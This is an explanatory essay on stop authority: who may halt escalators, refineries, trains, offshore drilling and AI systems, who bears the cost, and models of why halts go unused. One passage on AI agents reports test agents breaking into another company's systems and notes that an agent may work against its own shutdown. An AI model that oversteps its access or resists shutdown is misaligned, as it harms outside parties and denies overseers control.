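# Stop authority: who bears the cost of halting an automated process, and why the power to halt often goes unused

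## What is stop authority, and who holds it?

Stop authority is the recognised power of a person or body to halt a running process. Factory workers hold it over assembly lines, operators over refinery units, drivers over trains, regulators over fleets of aircraft, and technology companies over the AI systems on their servers. Nearly all of these powers exist to prevent harm that the process would cause if it kept running. Many go unused when they would have helped, and most research on the subject is about why. The person may have lacked the means or permission to act, missed the danger, or expected to suffer for acting.

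Few stop controls are simpler than an escalator's red button, which any rider can reach. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, fell at the bottom of a down escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. The machinery caught his clothing, which tightened around his throat. More than a dozen people passed him in the next 22 minutes, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), which drew on Boston press reports. Two briefly tried to help. Nobody pressed the button until an employee of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later. Atlanta Black Star's *'He Was Somebody'* (2026) carried an MBTA statement reminding people that anyone can stop an escalator with the red button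 at its top or bottom.

The MBTA then ran a public campaign to repeat that message. In late July the same escalator caught a second rider's clothing, and this time someone used the stop within about two minutes, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), legal scholar Oren Perez's study of legal powers to halt technology. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reported that the rider just ahead pressed the button and that the woman who fell injured her hand. In June, passers-by had also pressed the emergency stop for a person whose loose clothing had caught in an escalator, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026).

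The campaign may well have helped, but the video of McCluskey's death had been in the news since May, which was enough publicity by itself. The circumstances also differed. In February the riders walked past on a parallel staircase, while in July the person who pressed the button was standing on the same escalator. Two quick stops after one fatal delay are too few cases to separate these explanations.

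### The device, the permission and the power to use it

Discussions of "stop buttons" and "kill switches" often conflate three things. The first is the device, which is a button, valve or command that can halt the process. The second is formal authority, the power to halt the process that a rule, contract or job description grants. The third is real authority, a person's power to halt the process in practice without being overruled or punished for it.

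The distinction between formal and real authority comes from economics. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, defined the first as the right to decide and the second as effective control over decisions, and built a model to show how the two come apart. A superior and a subordinate must choose among several projects, and at the start neither knows what any project will pay. The superior investigates and learns the payoffs with probability *E*; the subordinate does so with probability *e*. Each can raise the chance of learning by working harder, at a rising cost. A superior who has learned the payoffs picks her own favourite, whatever the subordinate recommends. A superior who has learned nothing approves the subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice could turn out worse and because the interests of the two overlap to some extent. Her expected payoff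 is

*E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)*

where *B* is the profit from her favourite project, *α* is the fraction of *B* she can expect when the subordinate's favourite goes ahead, and *g(E)* is what her investigation costs her. The middle term is the one that matters here. With probability *(1 − E)·e* the subordinate settles the question without having any right to. Suppose the superior learns the payoffs one time in five and the subordinate four times in five. The subordinate then decides in 64 cases out of 100 and the superior in 20; in the other 16 neither knows enough and no project goes ahead.

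Overload lowers *E*, and so does urgency, because it leaves the superior little time to investigate. Both conditions are common where machines run continuously. A plant manager who has the formal right to halt six units but no time to study any of them will usually accept the shift operator's judgement about each, so the operator has real authority over the halt. Conversely, an operator could have the formal right to shut a unit down but no real authority, because the manager restarts it every time.

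Aghion and Tirole's model needs two adjustments before it fits a halt. First, when nobody in their firm has learned anything, nothing happens and both parties get zero, but a running process continues when nobody knows enough, along with any hazard it contains. Second, the subordinate in the model can lose control only if the superior overrules him on the spot, but an operator can halt a line successfully and be punished for it at the next pay review. The definition of real authority therefore has to cover punishment as well as overruling.

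What happened at Davis station is hard to explain by authority alone. The device was there, everyone had permission to use it, and no superior was there to overrule a rider who pressed the button. Real authority makes a halt possible, but someone must still recognise the danger, think of the button and decide to press it. Much the same is true of AI. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, an article of September 2026, Hall cited Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, as saying that a local cut-off is probably trivial to build, since someone can simply unplug a cable, but that companies would have little incentive to use one. The EU AI Act requires a "stop" button or similar procedure for high-risk systems, but leaves open whether anyone will decide to use it.

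### Refusing, recommending, ordering, and having to order

A single workplace may also have several levels of stop authority. The clearest example is the California Department of Industrial Relations' safety rule for oil refineries, in force since October 2017. Every employee, including contractors' staff, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm, but the unit may keep running without them. Every employee may also recommend that the operator in charge partly or completely shut down a process because of a safety hazard. The qualified operator in charge of the unit has the power to order the shutdown. The refinery's written procedures must state the conditions that require an emergency shutdown, and the operator must order one when those conditions occur.

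California wrote the rule after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. As Perez explains, US federal law assigns emergency shutdown to qualified operators and gives the employee closest to the hazard only the right to refuse dangerous work. The Supreme Court recognised that right in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), and federal law bans retaliation against workers who use it. The California rule also lets that employee recommend a shutdown, though the operator may decline. The employer must document every shutdown and every recommendation to shut down, so a recommendation that the operator turned down should be on record, but a worker's decision to keep quiet about a hazard won't be.

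Public bodies also hold different degrees of stop authority. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can inform those affected and recommend that the Secretary of Labor seek a court order, but cannot close the plant. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator may issue its own order for up to sixty days where a lawsuit is impracticable. The Seveso Directive, the European law on major industrial hazards, imposes a duty on member states, which "shall prohibit" the use of an establishment whose safety measures are seriously deficient.

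An operator with the power to order a halt has to judge whether the danger justifies it, and may have to defend that judgement later. If the operator instead has a duty to halt under a stated condition, they only have to establish that the condition has occurred, because whoever wrote the procedure already decided that it justifies a halt. The drawback is that the rule will sometimes require a halt that the operator can see is pointless.

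### Why one halt is harder than another

Who should hold which grade of power depends on what happens when the process stops. Perez asks four questions about any arrangement for halting a technology: what can be stopped and with what side effects, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a halt, and whose knowledge counts in deciding whether that evidence exists. The answers differ across four types of stop.

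| Type of stop | What a halt can reach | Who may halt | On what evidence | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (escalator) | The whole machine, at once and in general safely | Anyone present | A hazard in plain view | Any bystander's |
| Sequenced (chemical plant) | The process, in stages | Qualified operators; regulators and courts | Limits that standards and licences set in advance | Certified experts' and officials' |
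| Networked (railway) | One train, with effects on the others | Passengers raise an alarm; drivers and controllers also start halts and check alarms | Signals that rule books define for each role | Passengers' and staff's |
| Distributed (AI agents) | Part of the system at a time | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Largely the firm's own judgement | Split among developer, deployer and user |

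A chemical plant holds material under pressure, at high temperature or in the middle of a reaction. Simply cutting the power can set off the runaway reaction or toxic release that the halt was supposed to prevent. Engineers therefore design the shutdown as a sequence with several layers. An operator first responds to an alarm. If that fails, an automatic trip (a halt that equipment triggers when a measured value crosses a set limit) closes valves in a fixed order. Relief valves and physical containment back up the trip. Giving everyone there a stop button would be reckless, which is a good reason for the California rule to let all employees recommend a shutdown but only the qualified operator order one.

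When a train stops unexpectedly, the next train on the same track may run into it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book therefore required the rear guard to go back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay detonators, small charges that a passing wheel sets off. A driver who ran over one had to stop, and if no further signal followed, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal. Drivers, guards, gatekeepers and fog-signalmen all carried detonators on duty, so signalmen were not the only staff who could give the warning.

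Passengers have less power to stop a train than many of them suppose. If someone pulls the alarm on a modern British train at a platform, the brakes come on. Between stations, the alarm only sends a message to the driver, who may stop at once or continue to a platform where people can get off safely. In the terms used above, the passenger can then only recommend a stop, and the driver decides whether to order it. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. When they saw no response and could not open the doors, about thirteen of them, including some children, climbed out from the ends of the carriages onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers that their message had arrived.

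Control of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself through software tools and online accounts, can be divided among several firms. One may have developed the model, a second may have deployed it, and a third may own the computers. Each can halt only its own part, by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection. Tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent may still go ahead. In July 2026 about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Perez, who found no stop at all in roughly 80 per cent of 1,213 recorded AI incidents, adds that an agent may work against its own shutdown, though control would still be divided even if the agent obeyed perfectly.

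### Missed stops and needless stops

A person with stop authority can make two kinds of mistake. A missed stop is a failure to halt a process when halting it would have prevented harm, as happened at Davis in February. A needless stop is a halt that prevented no harm. Both labels depend on hindsight, and an operator who halts a unit on good evidence may still find that nothing was wrong.

Needless stops also cause harm. An escalator's emergency stop is immediate and can knock riders over, so Washington's transit authority used a gentler "glide stop", over as much as 60 inches, for ordinary halts. The British train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

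Designers cannot minimise both missed emergencies and needless halts, because a dangerous situation and a harmless one often look alike when someone must decide. A person on the ground at the foot of an escalator may be caught in it or may only have sat down. Anything that makes a halt more likely, such as a more conspicuous button, wider permission or a lower threshold for an automatic trip, will catch more real emergencies but also cause more needless halts. Better information can reduce both errors, but without it, reducing one increases the other.

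Washington's escalators show the tradeoff. The transit authority at first didn't publicise the stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. On British trains, the passenger alarm handle of 1933 was meant to stop the train, but today's alarm lets the driver decide whether to stop between stations. As a result, fewer trains stop in tunnels, but frightened passengers may wait longer for any sign that someone has heard them.

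Penalties are the other common tool. London's railway byelaws make it an offence, punishable by a fine, to activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause". Such a rule presumably deters some pranks, but it may also make an honest rider hesitate over whether the cause is reasonable enough. It is also hard to enforce where everyone present can stop the machine, because it may be impossible to find out afterwards who pressed the button.

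## What does a halt cost, and who pays?

A fine for pulling an alarm is one of the smaller costs of stopping a machine. An organisation that halts a process loses the output it would have produced and must pay to restart it. It may also owe money to others whose work it has interrupted. The person who ordered the halt bears separate costs, which may be trivial next to the organisation's but still large enough to determine whether anyone presses the button.

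### The organisation's costs

The cost of lost output depends on whether the organisation can make it up later. Oil that a company doesn't pump this year stays in the ground, where the company can pump it later. According to the US government's *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), a six-month pause in new deepwater wells would reduce Gulf of Mexico output by about 82,000 barrels a day in 2011, but all of that oil would be produced later. A power station can't make up the generation it misses in this way. If a 1,000-megawatt unit earns, say, $50 per megawatt-hour, each hour offline costs it $50,000 in revenue, minus whatever it saves on fuel.

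Restarting can take far longer than the problem that prompted the halt. In a running nuclear reactor, fission produces iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons and so damps the chain reaction. At full power, neutrons destroy the xenon about as fast as it forms. After a shutdown, the iodine, which has a half-life of about 6.6 hours, keeps producing xenon but neutrons no longer destroy it, so the xenon builds to a peak roughly ten hours later. Canada's CANDU reactors have too little spare reactivity to overcome that peak. If operators don't restart one within about half an hour, they have to wait about a day and a half for the xenon to decay. A false alarm that takes an hour to check can therefore lead to 36 hours of lost output, worth $1.8 million for the unit in the example above.

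Shutdowns also wear out equipment, because thick metal parts heat and cool unevenly. The designers of many American pressurised-water reactors allowed for about 400 trips from full power over a 40-year life. Few plants come close to that number, so wear is a poor reason to avoid any particular trip, although it does justify avoiding frequent ones.

When a regulator orders a halt, the restart may have to wait for proof that the hazard is gone. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 without setting a date for its return. Perez recounts that the agency lifted the order 20 months later, after specifying the changes each aircraft needed before flying again.

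A shutdown can also create a new danger. In July 2013 an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters cut its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. Shutting down the burning engine was reasonable, but nobody had made sure that the train would stay in place without it. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

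On a shared network, a halt also disrupts people who had nothing to do with the original problem. A stopped train delays the trains behind it, whichever company runs them. The same can happen with digital services. When a US government order barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

Contracts may require one firm to compensate another for such disruption. Every four weeks, Britain's railway companies compensate each other for delays under a scheme described below. A penalty is a cost to the firm that pays it, but another firm receives the money, so adding penalties to the cost of the disruption they compensate for would count the same loss twice.

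### The costs to the person who stops

The person who orders a halt does not bear most of these sums. They bear the private cost of stopping: blame, lost pay, damage to their career and anything else that falls on them personally. Suppose a halt costs a factory $500,000 and makes the shift supervisor miss a $2,000 production bonus. The supervisor bears less than half a per cent of the cost, but the lost bonus may be what they think about before stopping the line.

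Besides any money they lose, the person who halts a process usually has to justify the decision, often to a manager who wasn't there and already knows that nothing went wrong. Colleagues may be angry, particularly if the halt reduces a shared bonus or makes them stay late to catch up. If the halt looks needless in hindsight, it may also count against the person when they are next considered for promotion.

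There is less evidence on how often these things happen than the list suggests. *Features of a positive safety culture*, from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, advises that staff who report fatigue should be confident that they won't be punished or lose pay, and that colleagues shouldn't criticise or demean them. Reporting fatigue is different from halting a train, though either can take a worker off the job and disrupt the timetable. The regulator probably wouldn't give this advice if nobody feared those consequences, but the advice doesn't show how common they are.

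The evidence about the extra work is firmer. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Class investigation into factors affecting safety-critical human performance in signalling operations* (2020) drew on 39 investigation reports, 298 incident log entries, and observations and group interviews with signallers at four locations. Signallers grant line blockages, which keep trains off a stretch of track while people work on it. They told the investigators that filling in the forms and setting reminders on the controls could take longer than the work on the track. Several short blockages in a row could also be much more demanding than one long one, because most of the effort goes into setting a blockage up and taking it down.

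That extra work can itself become dangerous when people hurry to get things moving again. In December 2017 a freight train broke down near Heaton Norris signal box, outside Stockport, and the signals behind it stayed red. Two passenger trains stopped safely at the signals. Under growing pressure, the signaller gave both drivers permission by voice to pass the red signals, without realising this would put the trains on conflicting routes. One driver noticed the points were set wrongly and stopped. The other train went through the crossover at 30 miles an hour and narrowly missed the side of the first.

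### Why the cost shows and the benefit does not

A halt has a date, a duration and usually the name of the person who ordered it. If it prevented an accident, there is no accident to record as its benefit, and often nobody can tell whether one would have happened.

An operator might receive ten warnings in a career, each with a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident if ignored, and halt the unit every time. The company's records would show ten expensive interruptions. A colleague who ignored ten such warnings would have about an 82 per cent chance of avoiding an accident (0.98^10), and would have better production figures. A manager comparing the two records would probably prefer the colleague. Whether the halts were worthwhile depends on how bad the accident would have been, which neither record shows.

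The imbalance is smaller where someone can examine the process after it stops. An engineer may find a cracked pipe, which is evidence that the halt was needed. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX before any official finding of cause, but investigators later traced the problem to a design flaw in the flight-control system. Railways also keep records of near misses, which are about the closest available evidence of accidents that didn't happen.

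However, most recorded near misses are failures to stop. In June 2015 a signaller at Marshbrook, in Shropshire, mixed up two level crossings and let a tractor cross in front of a train, which passed just after the tractor cleared the line. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch reported that the signaller was retrained and monitored more closely. So failing to stop can also have personal consequences for the operator, provided that someone notices. If the signaller had told the tractor driver to wait, the only trace would have been a short delay to a farmer.

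Even the safer choice, refusing a doubtful request, carries a risk. Signallers know that someone who waits too long at such a crossing may lose patience and cross without permission, so refusing every doubtful request wouldn't give the fewest accidents.

### How British railways assign each minute of delay

Britain's railways record the cost of stopping more thoroughly than most industries. Network Rail owns the track and separate companies run most of the trains, so each side can lose fares when the other fails. They therefore need an agreed way to decide who caused each delay.

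The Delay Attribution Board's *Delay Attribution Principles and Rules* (2025) sets out the rules. A computer system called TRUST holds the timetable and logs when each train reaches, leaves or passes certain points. It subtracts the train's lateness at one recording from its lateness at the next, and any increase is the number of new delay minutes. If a train arrives at a station one minute late and leaves seven minutes late, the stop added six delay minutes.

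Someone then has to explain those six minutes. ORR's *Delay attribution review* (2019) says the industry's contracts require a cause for delays of three minutes or more. The system sends a request for an explanation to a control room or signal box, and Network Rail staff open an "incident" with a title, a two-character code for the cause and a four-character code for the responsible manager. The manager code identifies the organisation and can identify a particular part of its management. Staff can attach the knock-on delays of other trains to the same incident, so one stopped train may account for hundreds of minutes of delay.

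It matters for stop authority whether the cost of a halt falls on whoever ordered it or on whoever made it necessary. The rules generally assign delay according to its underlying cause. The Delay Attribution Board's *Amendments to the September 2024 Delay Attribution Principles and Rules* (2025) covers passengers who fall onto the platform while getting on or off a train. It assigns the delay to the operator of that train, including any delay from halting other trains as a result. A Network Rail signaller who stops traffic to protect the passenger therefore doesn't add those minutes to Network Rail's account.

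This protection has limits. Network Rail is responsible for circumstances within its control as operator of the network, whether or not it was at fault. If a signaller sends trains through in the wrong order, the delay is attributed to the area of the signal box where the last incorrect decision was made. A signaller who held a train for a hazard that nobody could later find might reasonably worry about how the delay would be coded. The Board seems aware of this problem, since in April 2023 it added a section on mitigation that turns out to have been unnecessary.

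Payments follow under a part of the track contracts called Schedule 8. Network Rail's *Payments for planned disruption on the railway* describes an automatic formula, which takes account of who caused the delay, how bad it was and how much fare revenue it is likely to cost, now and in future. The ORR sets a benchmark for each group of services, so that payments should come to zero at the expected level of performance. Put simply, for one group of services,

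*payment = (average lateness − benchmark) × rate*

and a negative result means that the money flows the other way. There is no standard price for a minute. As Network Rail's *Technical overview payments relating to disruption* (2019) explains, rates vary between companies and between types of service, and apply to average passenger lateness across a whole route and day. Network Rail's *Payments for disruption on the railway* adds that each cancellation counts as a set number of delay minutes.

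The benchmarks are based partly on past performance, so they already allow for a normal number of precautionary halts. One more halt still costs a company money, because it pays more if it is doing worse than its benchmark and receives less if it is doing better. The minutes also matter outside Schedule 8, because the ORR uses attribution data when it sets Network Rail's performance targets, and bidders for rail franchises have used the data in their bids.

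This system could make people less willing to stop trains, although companies pay each other and the signaller never receives a bill. The Board also tells staff to record job titles instead of names and to keep abusive comments out of the records. Any pressure on an individual would have to come through a manager who watches the figures. Mandy Geal, a workplace culture consultant, has argued that blame is widespread in the rail industry and that punitive targets for attributing fault take up time and cause frustration. Geal offered this as an opinion, without data on whether blame affects decisions to stop trains.

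The accident investigators came closer to answering the question but did not settle it. They found that signallers constantly trade safety against punctuality and are willing to grant a line blockage only when there is a gap between trains. Track workers may have to wait for a gap, and gaps have become rarer as services have grown more frequent. Yet the investigators did not include delay payments among the five main influences on signallers' decisions, which were workload, the design of equipment and procedures, the management of competence, knowledge gained from experience, and the structure of the organisation. Signallers would feel pressure to keep trains running even without payments between companies, because passengers and managers dislike delays. Delay attribution is therefore a plausible deterrent to stopping trains, but present evidence does not demonstrate that it has this effect.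 Separating the effect of the payments from the general pressure to avoid delays would require comparing similar signal boxes under different payment rules, or the same boxes before and after a change in the rules.

### The Gulf of Mexico drilling moratorium

On the railway, the companies that pay for a halt are at least parties to the same contracts. The US government's halt to deepwater drilling in 2010 imposed costs on many people who had no say in the decision, and some of those costs continued after the halt ended.

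The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people and starting an enormous oil spill. On 28 May the Interior Department ordered a six-month suspension of most new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet. Wells already producing oil could continue. Crews already drilling had to continue to the next point where they could safely secure the well, so the halt took time to carry out. The order stopped work on 33 rigs, according to *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*, an account by the national commission on the spill, republished by IADC, the drilling contractors' trade association.

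The officials who ordered the halt soon had to defend it. Senator Mary Landrieu of Louisiana called it "unnecessary, ill-conceived". Companies that supplied services to offshore drillers sued, and in June a federal court blocked the suspension, partly because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department replaced the order with one that had much the same effect. Perez recounts that the court then held the department in contempt and awarded more than $500,000 in fees, but an appeal court later reversed the finding.

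The number of jobs lost to the moratorium was itself disputed. An early Interior Department analysis put the temporary loss at 23,000. In the Institute for Energy Research's *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium* (2010), the economist Joseph Mason forecast a loss of 8,169 jobs in the region. In September the US government published an inter-agency estimate of up to 8,000 to 12,000. It had spoken to rig operators and found that most had kept their crews, so average employment of rig workers had fallen by only about 2,000.

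Getting from 2,000 rig workers to 12,000 jobs requires a multiplier, a number that converts a fall in one industry's spending into losses among its suppliers and in the shops where their workers spend money. A full multiplier gave nearly 20,000 lost jobs. The government assumed the true effect would be 40 to 60 per cent of that, because the halt was temporary and many firms were keeping their staff. *Estimating job losses due to the deepwater drilling moratorium*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, objected that this assumption accounted for most of the improvement on the earlier estimate. *Gulf Job-Losses Hocus-Pocus* (Kreutzer, 2010) argued that consistent reasoning would give 20,000 to 40,000. A much later article by Amanda Hale, which Perez cites, put the loss at roughly 60,000.

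| Estimate | Gulf Coast jobs lost | Basis or main point of dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Interior Department, preliminary | 23,000 | Assumed that companies would lay off all affected rig workers |
| Mason, for the Institute for Energy Research | 8,169 | A forecast published by a group that opposed the moratorium |
| US government, September 2010 | Up to 8,000–12,000 | Took 40 to 60 per cent of the full multiplier effect |
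| Kreutzer | 20,000–40,000 | Said that the government had applied its own logic inconsistently |
| Hale, cited by Perez | About 60,000 | Looked back in 2018 |

One of the lowest estimates came from an opponent of the moratorium, so the estimates don't divide neatly by politics. Local data support the lower estimates, at least for the first few months. Employment in the five Louisiana parishes most dependent on offshore drilling rose by 0.7 per cent between April and July, and by mid-September only 820 people in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas were claiming unemployment insurance for reasons they linked to the moratorium. Those figures can miss losses, because self-employed workers couldn't claim and the clean-up of the spill was creating work in the same places. On the other hand, the government's method assumed that drilling would otherwise have continued as normal, when many companies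 would surely have slowed down after such a disaster. The loss of about 2,000 rig jobs is the best-supported part of the estimate, and the rest depends heavily on the multiplier.

The government expected small businesses to suffer more than large ones from the halt. State and local governments also stood to lose tax revenue. Mason's forecast, in an article circulated by the House Natural Resources Committee (2010), included losses of $59.3 million for Louisiana and $22.8 million for Texas. BP, whose well had blown out, set up a $100 million charitable fund for rig workers in hardship. The supply firms lost business even though they hadn't caused the blowout and couldn't make rigs safer.

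The inter-agency analysis covered jobs, spending and delayed oil production, but had no section on what the moratorium might have saved by preventing another spill. That saving could have been considerable, because the first spill had occupied all the available response equipment and little would have been left to contain a second. No second blowout occurred, and nobody can know whether the moratorium was the reason.

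The costs also outlasted the halt. The government expected the moratorium to delay production of about 31,000 barrels a day in the last quarter of 2010 and 82,000 a day in 2011, or roughly 33 million barrels in total. About nine-tenths of that delay was expected after the moratorium was due to end. In Tulane University's *Drilling Moratorium Could Cripple State Economy*, Eric Smith of the Tulane Energy Institute warned that rigs would leave for other countries and that six months could become six years. Almost all the rigs were still in the Gulf in September 2010, but some left later. Permits for deepwater drilling fell by about 71 per cent, and two drilling companies went bankrupt.

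It is hard to say how much of this later damage the moratorium caused. The Interior Department issued new safety rules on 30 September, a few weeks before it lifted the moratorium, and companies had to comply with them to get a permit. Some called the rules a "de facto moratorium". Feinberg, in *Regulation of Offshore Drilling after the BP Spill*, argued that they unlawfully prolonged the stoppage by more than four months. But the government would probably have tightened its rules after Deepwater Horizon even without the moratorium, in which case at least some of the fall in permits would have happened anyway.

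## When is stopping worth it to the person who must decide?

The officials who halted deepwater drilling in 2010 could estimate what the halt would cost, but could only guess the chance of a second blowout. An operator deciding whether to shut down a plant has a similar problem. Simple algebra shows how likely an accident must be before a halt is worthwhile, and why it can be worthwhile for the organisation but not for the operator, even if everyone agrees on the facts.

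### Two thresholds for one danger

Suppose a halt costs the organisation *C*. If the process keeps running, an accident costing *L* will happen with probability *p*, and a halt would certainly prevent it. Letting the process run then costs *p·L* on average, so a halt is the cheaper choice when

*p > C/L*

The organisation's stopping threshold is the cost of a halt divided by the cost of the accident it would prevent. If a halt costs $200,000 and an accident $20 million, the threshold is a 1 per cent chance of an accident. At that threshold, 99 halts in 100 will turn out to be needless, but the organisation still breaks even because 100 halts cost as much as the one accident they prevent.

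The threshold depends on whose losses count towards *L*. If $15 million of the damage would fall on neighbours who never receive compensation, the owner's threshold is $200,000 divided by $5 million, or 4 per cent.

The operator pays neither *C* nor *L*. Suppose any halt costs them *c* in paperwork and arguments, and a needless one costs a further *a* in lost standing or bonus. If they let the process run and an accident follows, they pay a penalty *B* with probability *d*, since an investigation may not trace the accident to their decision. On average, halting costs the operator *c + (1 − p)·a* and carrying on costs *p·d·B*. Halting is cheaper when

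*p > (c + a)/(d·B + a)*

As an invented example, if *c* = 1, *a* = 4 and *B* = 40, all in weeks' pay, and *d* = 0.5, the operator's threshold is 5/24, or about 21 per cent. The operator therefore won't halt the process when the danger is between 1 and 21 per cent, although halting would save the organisation money on average. At 10 per cent, carrying on costs the organisation $2 million on average, ten times the cost of a halt, but the operator expects to lose 4.6 weeks' pay by halting and only 2 by doing nothing.

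The gap may be wider in practice, because often nobody can tell afterwards which halts were needless. If the operator bears *a* after every halt, the threshold is *(c + a)/(d·B)*, or 25 per cent.

People may also be more lenient towards someone who let harm happen than someone who caused it. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, a replication of earlier research on this "omission bias", found that participants saw a stronger causal link and more intention when harm came from an action. Both perceptions correlated with harsher moral judgements. Such leniency would lower *d* or *B* and so raise the operator's threshold. But participants also associated more regret with inaction, and an operator who expects to feel that regret has another reason to halt.

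### Changing the operator's costs

The same numbers allow a rough comparison of remedies.

| Change | *c* | *a* | *B* | *d* | Operator's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 40 | 0.5 | 21% |
| Double the penalty for a missed stop | 1 | 4 | 80 | 0.5 | 11% |
| Remove the extra cost of a needless stop | 1 | 0 | 40 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Remove that cost and most of the cost of any halt | 0.2 | 0 | 40 | 0.5 | 1% |
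| Remove all private costs of stopping | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0.5 | 0% |

Removing a four-week penalty for needless stops lowers the threshold more than adding forty weeks to the penalty for missed ones, because the operator pays the first penalty far more often. If the danger is 1 per cent, an operator who halts pays *a* 99 times in 100, while one who carries on pays *B* once in 200. Raising *B* alone would lower the threshold to 1 per cent only if *B* reached 992 weeks' pay, or about 19 years' pay. Harsher penalties might also encourage people to hide missed stops. If doubling *B* halved *d*, the threshold would stay at 21 per cent.

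The operator's threshold matches the organisation's when *a* is zero and *c* is 0.2, roughly one day's pay. So the best private cost of stopping in this model is small but not zero. With no such cost, the operator would lose nothing by halting at the slightest doubt, and the organisation could spend $200,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand danger with an expected cost of $20,000. Most people would rather finish their work than stop a plant for no reason, so the risk of needless stops is probably smaller than the formula implies.

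### When several people could stop the process

Giving more people stop authority may be a weaker safeguard than it looks, because only one of them has to act and each may leave it to the others. Diekmann (1985) analysed this as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Each of *N* players receives a benefit *U* if at least one volunteers, and every volunteer loses a smaller amount *K*. The players choose without knowing what the others will do.

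If one player were sure to act, everyone else would do better to hold back. The game therefore has *N* stable outcomes with exactly one volunteer, but, as Diekmann (1993) noted, players usually cannot reach one of them without coordination. There is also a solution in which everyone behaves alike and acts at random. Let *q* be the probability that a player holds back. Acting yields *U − K* for certain. Holding back yields *U* unless all the others hold back too, so it is worth *U·(1 − q^(N−1))* on average. Players will leave the choice to chance only if the two are equal, which requires *q^(N−1) = K/U*. The probability that nobody acts is therefore

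*q^N = (K/U)^(N/(N−1))*

If the cost of acting is one quarter of the benefit, a person alone always acts. With two players, each acts 75 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody acts is about 6 per cent. With five, each acts only 29 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody acts rises to 18 per cent. That chance approaches 25 per cent as the group grows.

When the chance of an accident is about 56 per cent, the operator in the worked example loses a quarter as much by halting as they can expect to save. A lone operator would always halt at that risk, but five operators with equal authority, each exposed to the full penalty, would leave the process running almost one time in five.

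An organisation can provide the missing coordination by naming the person who must act, as California's refinery rule does, but the arrangement then depends on that person's attention.

Whether dividing the cost makes someone more likely to act depends on how it is divided. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, showed that inaction still becomes more likely as the group grows if several people can volunteer but only one of them has to do the job. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) assumed that the cost falls steeply with each additional volunteer, in which case larger groups can be more likely to act if the cost is low enough to begin with. In *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing* (2026), players who face the same problem repeatedly can keep up an efficient pattern of volunteering if they are patient enough, because everyone expects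 cooperation to end if anyone breaks the pattern.

It also helps if some people have less to lose than others. In *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) let players differ in how much they lose by volunteering, and found that average welfare always rises with group size, even where the chance of success does not. In a very large group, everyone does as well as a lone player with the smallest possible loss would. If that result carries over to a plant, adding one person who can halt it with little to lose may be worth more than adding several who would all risk their promotion.

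### What people do in experiments

Diekmann linked the game to "diffusion of responsibility", the tendency of bystanders to leave an emergency for others to handle. In the best-known experiment, by the psychologists Darley and Latané in 1968, a participant was less likely to report a staged seizure when more bystanders seemed to be present. Each group had only one real participant, so the experiment could not show whether a victim is less likely to get help from a larger group.

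Later experiments mostly contradict that prediction. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that larger groups were still more likely to have at least one volunteer. They could explain this by assuming some randomness in people's choices. A small tendency to volunteer against one's own interest matters little in a pair, but among twelve people it will often produce a volunteer.

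In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) tested much larger groups, assigning 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia to groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100 for a single decision. The benefit was €10 each, and volunteering cost €5 or €8. In groups of three with the lower cost, 31 per cent volunteered, almost exactly as predicted. In the group of 103, the theory predicts under 1 per cent, but 21 per cent volunteered. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. Among the three-person groups, a third had none at the lower cost and 59 per cent had none at the higher.

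The higher cost clearly discouraged volunteers only in groups of three. Private costs may matter less when many people can act, but the evidence is limited because there was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost. The larger groups also wasted money. In the group of 103, about 22 people each paid €5 for something that one of them could have provided.

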